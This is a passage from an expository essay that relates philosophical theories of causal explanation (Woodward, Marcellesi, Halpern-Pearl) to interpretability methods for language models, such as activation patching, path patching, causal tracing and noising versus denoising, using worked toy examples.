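Evaluating such a claim requires care about how the change is made. If the player gets rid of the blue spot by using an unchalked cue, the cue may slip, and then the shot fails because of the slip. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore define what-if questions in terms of interventions, idealised manipulations that can affect the outcome only through the factor under study. Wiping the spot off the rolling ball without disturbing its motion would be an intervention on the spot. Controlled experiments try to approximate this. Salmon also trusted controlled experiments,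 but Woodward's version doesn't require anyone to find enough naturally occurring cases of each kind.

### The hexed salt and the diamond

Marcellesi (2016) argues that Woodward's theory does not solve the relevance problem either, in the chapter "Interventions, Invariance and Explanatory Relevance: Not So Fast" of the doctoral dissertation *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*. In the version of the theory that the chapter criticises, a generalisation helps to explain an outcome if it is true of the actual case and would stay true under at least one intervention that, according to the generalisation, changes the outcome. Kyburg's law about hexed salt fails this test because it covers only salt that is under the spell, so it implies nothing about what would happen to salt that is not.

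Marcellesi then gives it an alternative. A technician lays out samples of two minerals, hexed salt and diamond. The experimenter picks one sample at random and drops it in water. Let M be 1 if the sample is hexed salt and 0 if it is diamond, and let D be 1 if it dissolves and 0 if it doesn't. The generalisation is D = M.

The experimenter picks hexed salt and it dissolves, so M = 1 and D = 1. If some small difference had led the experimenter to pick the diamond, it would not have dissolved, so D = M would still have been true. Because the generalisation holds in both cases, Woodward's theory implies that the sample dissolved because it was hexed salt, when in fact it dissolved because it was *salt*. Anyone who relied on the theory's explanation to produce something soluble would succeed, but would waste effort on having the salt hexed.

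Marcellesi considers six replies and rejects all of them:

- **The explanation is correct in this setting, because diamond was the only alternative.** Then it is hard to see what was wrong with Kyburg's original example, and Woodward's theory loses one of its supposed advantages over Hempel's.
- **M = 0 should stand for ordinary salt.** In that case D = M would fail the test, as it should. But nothing in the theory forbids the comparison with diamond, and there was no ordinary salt on the table. Woodward has conceded that there is much more to be said about how to choose variables.
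- **No intervention could turn this particular lump of salt into a diamond.** The variable concerned whichever sample the experimenter picked, not a particular lump. In any case, Woodward requires only that an intervention be logically or conceptually possible.
- **"Hexed" is not a natural property, so it should not appear in a variable.** A rule this strict would also exclude "took 20 mg of a statin every night for three months", which is exactly the sort of cause that medical researchers study.
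- **The theory can explain why the result seems odd, since comparing hexed with ordinary salt shows that the spell does nothing.** It can, but the odd result still follows from the theory.
- **"Salt" gives a deeper explanation than "hexed salt".** Woodward and Hitchcock measure depth by the what-if questions that a generalisation answers. Each of these answers one, and not the same one, so their measure doesn't rank either above the other.

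The objection defeats the claim that answering a single what-if question is enough for an explanation, but it does much less damage to what-if questions as a method. The problem is that changing M changes two things at once. A researcher could replace M with one variable for whether the sample is salt and another for whether it is hexed, and change each separately. Removing the spell from the salt would not stop it from dissolving, and putting a spell on the diamond would not make it dissolve. Marcellesi treats the comparison between hexed and ordinary salt as unable to cancel the bad explanation, but it is the experiment that anyone who doubted that the spell mattered would run next.

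That works only if we already know how to divide the variable into properties. This is easy with salt, because we know some chemistry and can rule out spells. In a neural network, it may be the hardest part, because no one labels the properties in advance.

Marcellesi's preferred solution adapts philosopher Michael Strevens's theory. Roughly, a factor explains an outcome if it is an essential part of a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the outcome. Marcellesi adds that the factor must not logically imply another factor that would qualify by itself. Being hexed salt implies being salt, which qualifies, so being hexed salt does not explain the outcome. This is the right answer here, but Marcellesi notes that the added condition also excludes every combination of qualifying factors. The solution is also one way to approach proportionality, the question of how specific a description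 of the cause should be.

### A network with one idle coordinate

The pool shot has a counterpart in a network much like the earlier one with a plural subject and a capital letter. Suppose the hidden state is a pair of numbers (m, c), where m plays the part of the momentum and c the part of the chalk. The skip connection again carries both numbers unchanged to the last layer, and the output is

y = 2m + 0c

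For one input, the state is (1, 1), so y = 2. The table shows what happens if a researcher changes the state after the first layer and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

| Change after the first layer | State at the last layer | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 |
| c from 1 to 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| m from 1 to −1 | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| Both | (−1, 0) | −2 |

The change to c reaches the last layer intact but does not change y. By the mark test, c is transmitted just as well as m is. Requiring constancy would not distinguish c from m either, because both numbers stay the same from layer to layer, as charge does on an isolated ball.

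The last row corresponds to the hexed salt and the diamond. Changing the state from (1, 1) to (−1, 0) changes the output from 2 to −2. Someone who ran only this comparison would know that the state mattered, but would have no reason to credit m rather than c. The two rows above it settle the question because each changes only one coordinate.

Observation without intervention can give even worse results. Suppose that in all the text the researcher has, c is 1 whenever m is 1, and c is 0 whenever m is −1. Then the formula y = 4c − 2 predicts every output perfectly, though the network does not compute y this way. Salmon's remedy would be to compare cases where m is 1 and c is 1 with cases where m is 1 and c is 0, but the text contains no cases of the second kind. The researcher can still create one by setting c to 0 inside the network when m is 1.

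In this example it would be quicker to read the answer off the formula, where c has a coefficient of zero. Real networks have many nonlinear layers between a hidden state and the output, so there is usually no such coefficient to read. And even here, the zero appears only because of the choice of coordinates. We could describe the same state by u = m + c and v = m − c, and then the output is

y = u + v

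Now both coordinates matter. At (1, 1), u is 2 and v is 0. If we change u to 0 and keep v at 0, m and c both become 0 and y falls from 2 to 0. The network is the same, but changing u alone changes both m and c. A researcher working with u and v would find that both properties are relevant.

### What a solution has to specify

A researcher who claims that a feature matters to a network's output has to specify which property they mean, what alternative they are comparing it with, and what else stays fixed. Leaving out any of these can make the claim ambiguous, even in a network this small.

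Naming a component or an activation doesn't specify a property, any more than naming the cue ball does. In the example, "the hidden state matters" is true but doesn't distinguish m from c. To identify m, the researcher needs to give the direction in which the state changes when m changes and c stays fixed. The researcher also needs to specify the output. If a second output were equal to c, c would be the only property that mattered to that output, but it would still be irrelevant to y.

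The value that replaces m determines the size of the effect and sometimes whether there is one. If y = 2m, changing m from 1 to −1 lowers y by 4, while changing it from 1 to ½ lowers y by only 1. Suppose the network picks the word "are" if y is positive and "is" if y is negative. The first change then switches the word from "are" to "is", while the second leaves it the same. A researcher who tried only the smaller change and looked only at the chosen word might conclude that m does not matter.

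When one part of the state can influence another, the effect of changing a part depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Suppose a middle layer now adds 3c to m, and the output y is still twice m at the last layer. On an input where m starts at 1 and c at 0, m stays at 1 and y is 2. If the researcher changes c to 1 and lets the middle layer respond, m rises to 4 and y rises to 8. If the researcher makes the same change but holds m at 1 after the middle layer, y stays at 2, because c affects the output only through m.

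## What activation patching compares

Researchers usually test such claims in a real network with activation patching. They copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measure how much the output changes. The two inputs determine the alternative, and whatever the researchers do not overwrite is the background. The property being tested is harder to identify, because copying an activation copies every feature it represents, not only the one the researchers have in mind.

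### Three runs and a measurement

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome".

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
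2. **Corrupted run.** Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Later layers compute from the new value as usual.
4. **Measurement.** Compare the outputs, for example by the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

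Researchers often rescale the result so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

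If the output shifts towards "Paris", the patched activation was enough to produce that answer in that context. If the output stays the same, the activation may still carry relevant information that has no effect until another component supplies the rest. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, gives the same rule for the first case, but its rule for the second, that the relevant information was somewhere else, can therefore be wrong.

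### Noising and denoising

Write a for the clean input, a′ for the corrupted one and M(a) for the activation that component M computes on a. Y(a, M(a′)) is then the output when the network runs on a but M has its value from a′. A researcher can patch in either direction, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the two effects as follows:

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

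The landmark experiment uses denoising, since it puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They stress that neither result implies the other.

Two small circuits show why. Let A and B be components that equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

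- If the output is 1 only when A and B are both 1, denoising A has no effect, because B is still 0. Noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0.
- If the output is 1 when either of them is 1, denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1. Noising A has no effect, because B is still 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. If the corrupted prompt is a pair of random words, noising identifies both words, the head and the neuron as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the clean values of everything before it, so restoring the neuron alone is enough to recover "Prize".

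A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could therefore dismiss a component that matters. The gap between the two effects is an interaction effect, which depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say noising is currently the default way to measure a component's importance.

### Patching a connection

Replacing a component's output affects every later component that takes it as input. Path patching applies the same test to a single connection by sending the replacement to one chosen component while all the others receive the original.

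Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain this with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a skip connection. Written out in full, the output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output. Path patching treats the four appearances as separate variables and changes some without changing the others. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples its input, the clean x is 1 and the corrupted x is 0. The clean output is 3(2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12.

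| What gets the corrupted value of f₀ | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that reads it | 3(0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 4 | 8 |
| Only f₁ | 3(0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 |
| Only the final sum | 3(2 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 |

Most of f₀'s influence therefore goes through f₁. The two separate drops add up to 8 because the network adds the two routes at the end. In a deeper network, where a later nonlinear layer takes both routes as input, the drops may not add up this way.

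Path patching can also separate two arrangements that look the same when a researcher patches whole components. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens its signal.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the indirect object circuit. They found the name movers and negative name movers by patching only the direct connection from one head at a time to the logits. Patching a name mover's connection sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching a negative name mover's raised it. They then found the four S-inhibition heads by patching the connections into the name movers' queries.

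Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used it to test a published explanation of induction heads, the heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they make "athan" more likely. In the simplest version of the explanation, an induction head needs only the current token, the candidate token it might copy, and a previous token head's signal about what came before that candidate. In a small two-layer model, the researchers kept these inputs and replaced all the others with values from unrelated text. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, the simple explanation scored 28.2%. When they also kept routes from the relevant tokens through the other first-layer heads, the score rose to 48.6%, which suggests the explanation was partly right but still left out more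 than half of what these heads did.

Paths are more specific than components, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that finding the important paths does not confirm which information travels along them. Wang and colleagues needed a separate experiment to show that the name movers copy names. They applied a head's fixed matrix to the residual stream at the position of a name and converted the result to logits. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

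### One network and three input pairs

The network with one idle coordinate shows which effects a patch can and cannot separate. Its hidden state is (m, c) and its output is y = 2m + 0c, so c does not affect the output. On the clean input, the state is (1, 1) and y = 2. The researcher patches the whole state, replacing both m and c with their values from a corrupted input.

| State on the corrupted input | What differs from the clean input | y after the patch | Noising effect |
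|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | m and c | −2 | 4 |
| (−1, 1) | m only | −2 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | c only | 2 | 0 |

As before, the researcher can tell which of m and c matters only by changing them one at a time. But here the researcher overwrites the same two numbers in all three experiments, so separating m from c depends on finding inputs that differ in only one of them.

Patching a whole activation therefore identifies what carries the information, and the choice of input pair isolates a particular property. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about full layers, which encode many features and have many causal roles. Showing that a layer matters does not show how it encodes the relevant information or how the network uses it.

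The effect in the last row is 0 because m had the same value in both inputs, so patching the hidden state left m unchanged. The state does carry m, and the 0 does not show that the state is irrelevant to y.

### Choosing what to vary

Heimersheim and Nanda present this dependence as the method's main advantage over ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros or with its average. When a model reads "The Colosseum is in", its activations represent that the text is in English, concerns a particular landmark and states a location. Ablation can disturb all three at once. With patching, the researcher can replace the prompt with an Italian translation to look for where the model represents the language, or with "The Louvre is in" to look for where it handles the landmark.

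The indirect object task allows finer distinctions. Suppose that the clean sentence names John and then Mary, and that John then gives Mary a drink. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways of corrupting it, including these:

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | The right answer is now John, the first name | The identity and position of the indirect object |
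| Mary, John … Mary | The right answer is now John, still the second name | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John, Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | The fact that a name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the names change and none occurs twice | Everything specific to the task |

Activation patching doesn't detect the effects of information that is the same in both prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can identify components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that respond to the mention of a political leader or establish that the answer is a country. Replacing an output with an average likewise preserves whatever the averaged sentences have in common. When Wang and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with averages, they averaged over sentences with three different names. An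 average over ordinary sentences from the task would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, because every such sentence repeats a name.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A researcher using these prompts to find where the model stores facts about animals would also pick up components that merely favour common words. To correct for this, they add matching prompts that ask which animal is smaller and average the signed effects. A preference for common words helps on one version and hurts on the other, so its effects cancel out.

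Recent studies build such controls in from the start. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 short Python programs in three versions each: one in which code and description agree, one with a changed description (such as "odd" for "even") and one with a changed piece of code. Every change kept the number of tokens the same. The first and second versions differ only in the description, and the first and third only in the code. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, patching the residual stream had the most effect at the changed words in early layers, at a few tokens between those words and the end of the prompt in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers.

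### How much the results change

Two ways of corrupting the same task can produce very different lists of important heads. Zhang and Nanda first replaced only the second mention of the subject with the other name. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, and found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that the first corruption traces which name is the indirect object or its position, while the second shows where the model processes the names.

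Vaidvanathan and colleagues (2026) report a larger reversal. They measured noising effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names. The induction head L5H5 ranked second, with an average effect of 1.08 on the logit difference. When the corruption swapped the names instead, all four induction heads fell outside the top 26. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, so a researcher who swapped the names and kept the 26 highest-scoring heads would have built a circuit with no induction heads.

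The likely reason is that induction heads help signal that a name has occurred before. A sentence with three different names repeats none of them, so patching from it removes that signal. A sentence with the names swapped still repeats one, so patching from it leaves much of the signal in place.

The type of corruption also affects how much the results of noising and denoising differ. With swapped names, the two methods gave similar rankings of the heads, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51.

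Some corruptions cause trouble because they are not natural alternatives. One older method adds random noise to the vectors for the important words. Zhang and Nanda found that on clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. After the researchers added noise to the second mention of the subject, the name movers divided their attention almost evenly between the right name (26%) and the wrong one (21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible.

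Zhang and Nanda show that the choice of output metric also matters, because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two negative name movers went undetected. With three unrelated names, the probability was about 0.0005 and both went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both negative name movers in each case.

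Probability also exaggerates some effects, since adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can also mislead. The wrong answer usually has a high logit in the corrupted run, so a patch that merely damages the model may lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. They advise checking the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

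### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known use of the noise method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the subject of a factual prompt so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored clean activations one place at a time. The largest effect came from restoring early-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. They concluded that these layers store factual associations.

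To confirm this, they applied ROME, their method for rewriting a fact by changing a model's weights, at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and those in the middle layers carried over best to other phrasings and did the least damage to neighbouring facts. This looks like strong support because two quite different experiments pointed to the same region.

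Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they added noise to the subject, they found the same clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with another one, the peak almost disappeared. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. Part of the original peak also came from restoring several neighbouring layers together. Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, and the sum of those separate effects did not reproduce the joint effect. These results weaken the evidence for one decisive region, though Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the original result was an illusion, and word replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

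Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned the second experiment in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Many studies had tested a claim about location by editing the model there and checking whether its behaviour changed. A successful edit, they argued, does not show that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the edit had to be made there, or that no other place would have been better. When they compared localization and editing directly, they found what their subtitle calls "surprising differences".

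Editing a layer's weights can change a network's output even when patching that layer does not. Suppose that the first layer of a network writes m = 1 into the residual stream, the second layer adds nothing, and the output is 2m. Patching the first layer changes the output, and patching the second does not. But if someone edited the second layer's weights so that it added −2 to m whenever m is 1, the output would change from 2 to −2. Patching does not reveal this possibility because it tests only the computation that the network performs with its current weights.

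Researchers who edit models still kept using causal tracing as a guide. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit up to 10,000 facts, came with a refinement of causal tracing that resembles path patching. According to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), researchers restored a clean activation while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, to separate the role of the MLP layers from that of attention. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer toy model, found higher scores for the first MLP layer, and edited that layer. The higher score makes the first layer a reasonable place to start, but doesn't by itself make it the better one to edit.

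### Relevant compared with what

On contrastive accounts of explanation, a head's importance can still belong to the network even if the head ranks second with one corruption and outside the top 26 with another. These accounts hold that an explanation shows why one thing happened *rather than* some particular alternative. The speed of the eight ball explains why it dropped into the corner pocket rather than stopping short, and its direction explains why it went into the corner pocket rather than the side pocket. Both explanations are correct, and neither makes the other property unimportant.

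L5H5 matters a good deal to the difference between a sentence that repeats a name and one that doesn't, but much less to the difference between two sentences that repeat different names. Both are facts about the network, because the weights determine the result once the researcher has fixed the component, the pair of inputs, the direction of the patch and the metric. It is a mistake to report that L5H5 is or isn't important without stating which inputs were compared.

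Some disagreements come from poor measurement, and this defence does not cover them. If noise breaks the name movers, or if a probability is already too close to zero to fall further, the researcher has measured the intended contrast badly. Choosing another corruption or metric then corrects an error.

Some philosophical definitions of causation don't specify a contrast. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply Woodward's view of causation to language models. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. One successful contrast is enough to establish a cause, even if another pair of prompts gives a null result. To show that a component is irrelevant, a researcher would have to show that no possible intervention on it would change the output, which testing a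 few pairs of prompts cannot do. However, a head that changes the output slightly on one strange input counts as a cause just as much as a head that the model relies on constantly, so researchers who want to rank components still have to choose their comparisons.

A harder problem is that a definite contrast may still include too much. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country, age and building material. If a patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the component may carry the city, or the identity of the landmark, which later layers use to look up the city. Comparing the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre could help separate these possibilities. Both are in Paris, so patching a component that carries only the city should not change the answer when the prompt asks what the landmark is made of.

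Some properties cannot be changed on their own by choosing different prompts. Two prompts about French landmarks can differ in city while the country stays the same, but landmarks in different countries are always in different cities. To change only the country, a researcher would have to intervene on part of the activation.

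## When a component's effect depends on the rest of the network

Even if a researcher could change exactly one property, a null result would not show that the property is irrelevant, because something else in the network may produce the same output without it. For example, if a stray bullet breaks a window just before a baseball would have, the window would have broken without the bullet, and a test based only on that fact would wrongly conclude that the bullet didn't matter. Tracing what happened correctly identifies the bullet as the cause. As Salmon points out, the ball never meets the glass, so it plays no part in explaining why the glass broke.

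Philosophers call this preemption. One cause produces the effect, and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not. In the related case of overdetermination, two causes act together and either would have been enough. Suppose two rocks hit a bottle at the same instant. The bottle would have broken even if one of them had missed, so the simple test implies that neither rock broke it. Tracing does better here too, because it shows that both rocks reached the bottle.

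### Holding the actual events fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl combined the two approaches in a definition of actual causation, the causing of one particular event. The definition still uses what-if questions, but it takes account of what really happened on the way to the effect. They first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. We describe a situation by variables and by equations that determine some variables from others. In the 2015 version, certain variables having certain values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

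- **AC1.** The variables really have those values, and the outcome really occurs.
- **AC2.** We can prevent the outcome by changing those variables, if necessary while holding some of the others at the values they actually had.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of the candidate cause meets the first two conditions. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause too.

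The "but-for" test that lawyers use is the special case of AC2 in which we hold nothing fixed. Halpern's main example shows why it helps to be able to hold things fixed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Her rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and hers has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

If Suzy doesn't throw and everything else is allowed to respond, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle whatever we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

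It would be hard to make Billy's rock miss just because it missed originally, but a researcher can easily do the equivalent in a network by saving an activation and writing it back after changing something earlier, much as in path patching.

The versions of the definition differ on overdetermination. If both rocks hit the bottle together, neither throw is a cause by itself under the 2015 version, because the bottle still breaks when one throw is removed and the other stays at its actual value. The two throws together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Under the 2001 version, we can also imagine that the other throw didn't happen, so each throw is a cause by itself. Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

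Halpern (2008) argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that equations alone do not determine what causes what, and added a theory of defaults, or what normally happens. A trained network supplies a complete set of equations but no defaults, so the researcher has to choose another state to compare with the actual one, as they do when they use a corrupted prompt.

### Computing every cause of a prediction

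*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the 2015 definition to networks whose inputs influence one another. In its example, a bank's network scores loan applicants on five yes-or-no features. One applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network estimates the risk of default at 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. A separate causal model describes how the five features affect one another.

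Changing the expenses from high to low brings the risk down to 0.41, so the high expenses are a cause. Changing only the negative cashflow leaves the risk above 0.5 because, given this applicant's circumstances, the causal model then switches unsecured exposure on. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, "off", the same change brings the risk below 0.5. The negative cashflow is therefore a second cause, which the but-for test would have missed.

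Strobel and colleagues' algorithm finds every minimal cause. Of 115 completed runs on randomly generated problems, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none, so a method that stopped at the first cause would usually have missed others. They also built a causal model for a network that flags American food-assistance households for a review of benefit errors. When they ignored the dependencies among the inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found this way were spurious according to the causal model. That percentage is reliable only if the causal model is correct, as they assume.

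The search requires a lot of computation because each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay at its actual value or respond freely, which gives up to 3ⁿ combinations for n variables. For 28 variables, this is about 2.3 × 10¹³. The algorithm finished every run of that size within three minutes by ruling out large groups of combinations at once, but every run with 34 variables exceeded the time limit. These variables are inputs to the network, not components inside it. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the same count gives about 5 × 10⁶⁸ combinations.

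### Causes that single patches miss

Interpretability researchers have mostly used something close to the but-for test, changing one component at a time and observing the output. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this approach has the same blind spots as the test. GPT-2 small's backup name mover heads, which compensate when the name movers are disabled, are a case of preemption. So is the "Hydra effect", in which later layers of a language model compensate for a disabled layer. Researchers who disable one head at a time will find the head that had the effect but miss its backup. Disabling the known heads first can reveal the backups.

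Overdetermination is harder to uncover because there may be no known cause to remove first. Mueller imagines two neurons that each push a third almost to its maximum. Disabling either one alone makes little difference, so a search over single neurons could discard both. If one neuron detects geography terms and the other detects politics terms, they may still have nearly the same effect on a narrow set of questions about countries. More varied questions might show that their effects differ. Mueller therefore recommends using diverse prompts, and testing each component both by disabling it when it is active and by activating it when it isn't.

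It isn't clear how often this matters. Mueller concedes that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination. When several components push the output the same way, their effects usually add up, so each can still be detected by itself. He still rejects the idea that missing a few causes is acceptable. Networks may encode some kinds of features more redundantly than others, in which case researchers would keep missing the same kinds. Effects in a network also come in degrees, but researchers usually keep only the components whose measured effects exceed some threshold, and so treat those with small effects as if they were not causes.

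A single patch can also miss the early steps of a computation. Mueller takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder. The same can happen with two components, A and B, if B copies A and the output is

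y = min(1, 1 − A + B)

When A is 1, B is 1 and y is 1. Setting only B to 0 lowers y to 0. Setting A to 0 also sets B to 0, but y stays at 1. So patching A changes B and patching B changes y, but patching A does not change y.

Mueller found a practical case in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Researchers had studied how it continued numbered lists, and their circuit contained a feature in an attention layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features leading to it. When Mueller ran the same method again to explain that feature's activation, he found earlier features that respond to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, and then to increasing lists. However, including every local dependency would soon make a circuit too large to understand.

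He briefly considers Salmon's conserved quantities as an alternative to counterfactuals, but doesn't settle what a transformer would conserve, and he keeps counterfactual tests.

### Redundant parts and joint parts

We can detect some of these cases without searching every combination by comparing the effects of noising and denoising. Let A and B again be components that equal 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the output y for each combination of their values, and the effects of patching A.

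| | y = max(A, B) | y = min(A, B) | y = A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only A clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B clean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A (row 1 minus row 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising effect of A (row 2 minus row 4) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction (noising minus denoising) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the output is the maximum of A and B, the two are redundant because either one is enough, whereas the minimum needs both. The interaction is the change in A's effect when B goes from corrupted to clean. It is negative when B makes A less important and positive when B makes A more important. If the output is the sum, the interaction is zero because A contributes the same amount whatever B is.

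In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use these patterns to find circuits. They call the minimum an AND gate, the maximum an OR gate and the sum an ADDER gate. Noising can recover every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate. The reverse is true of denoising, and either method can recover every input to an ADDER gate. They therefore use both. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate.

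In the language models that Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, and AND gates often joined routes for different functions that were all necessary. This fits the toy cases. But the classification depends on how strict the two searches are. If the noising search keeps weaker connections than the denoising search, some additive connections will look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues compute a score to check for this misalignment.

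### Why the skip connection causes interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the gap between noising and denoising isn't confined to special arrangements. In the notation used earlier, with clean input a, corrupted input a′ and component M, they define the interaction effect as

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

This is the noising effect, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), minus the denoising effect, Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because it measures what M's clean output does when everything that bypasses M stays corrupted. Noising therefore measures

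noising effect = pure indirect effect + INT

Skip connections run past every attention head and MLP layer, so choosing a different component does not avoid this dependence on the rest of the network. Let h be what an attention head adds to the residual stream and r be everything else in the stream at that point, including the vector carried around the layer by the skip connection and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Later layers receive the sum r + h. Noising changes h while r is clean, and denoising changes h while r is corrupted. Because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum, the same change in h can have a different effect in each case.

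The size of the interaction depends on the inputs. For example, suppose the later layers compute (r + h)², and both r and h fall from 1 on the clean input to 0 on the corrupted one.

- The output is 4 with both clean, 1 with either one corrupted and 0 with both corrupted.
- The noising effect of h is 4 − 1 = 3, and the denoising effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The interaction is 2.
- If r and h were only ½ on the clean input, the two effects would be ¾ and ¼, and the interaction would be ½. Halving both changes cuts it to a quarter.
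- If the later layers computed 2(r + h) instead of the square, both effects would be 2 and the interaction would be 0.

The general formula in the paper has the same three ingredients:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output, averaged over the region between the four runs. These derivatives measure how curved the later computation is. In the first example, both changes are 1 and the second derivative of the square is 2, so the formula gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. The interaction is zero if the corruption leaves either the component's output or what bypasses it unchanged, or if their effects add up.

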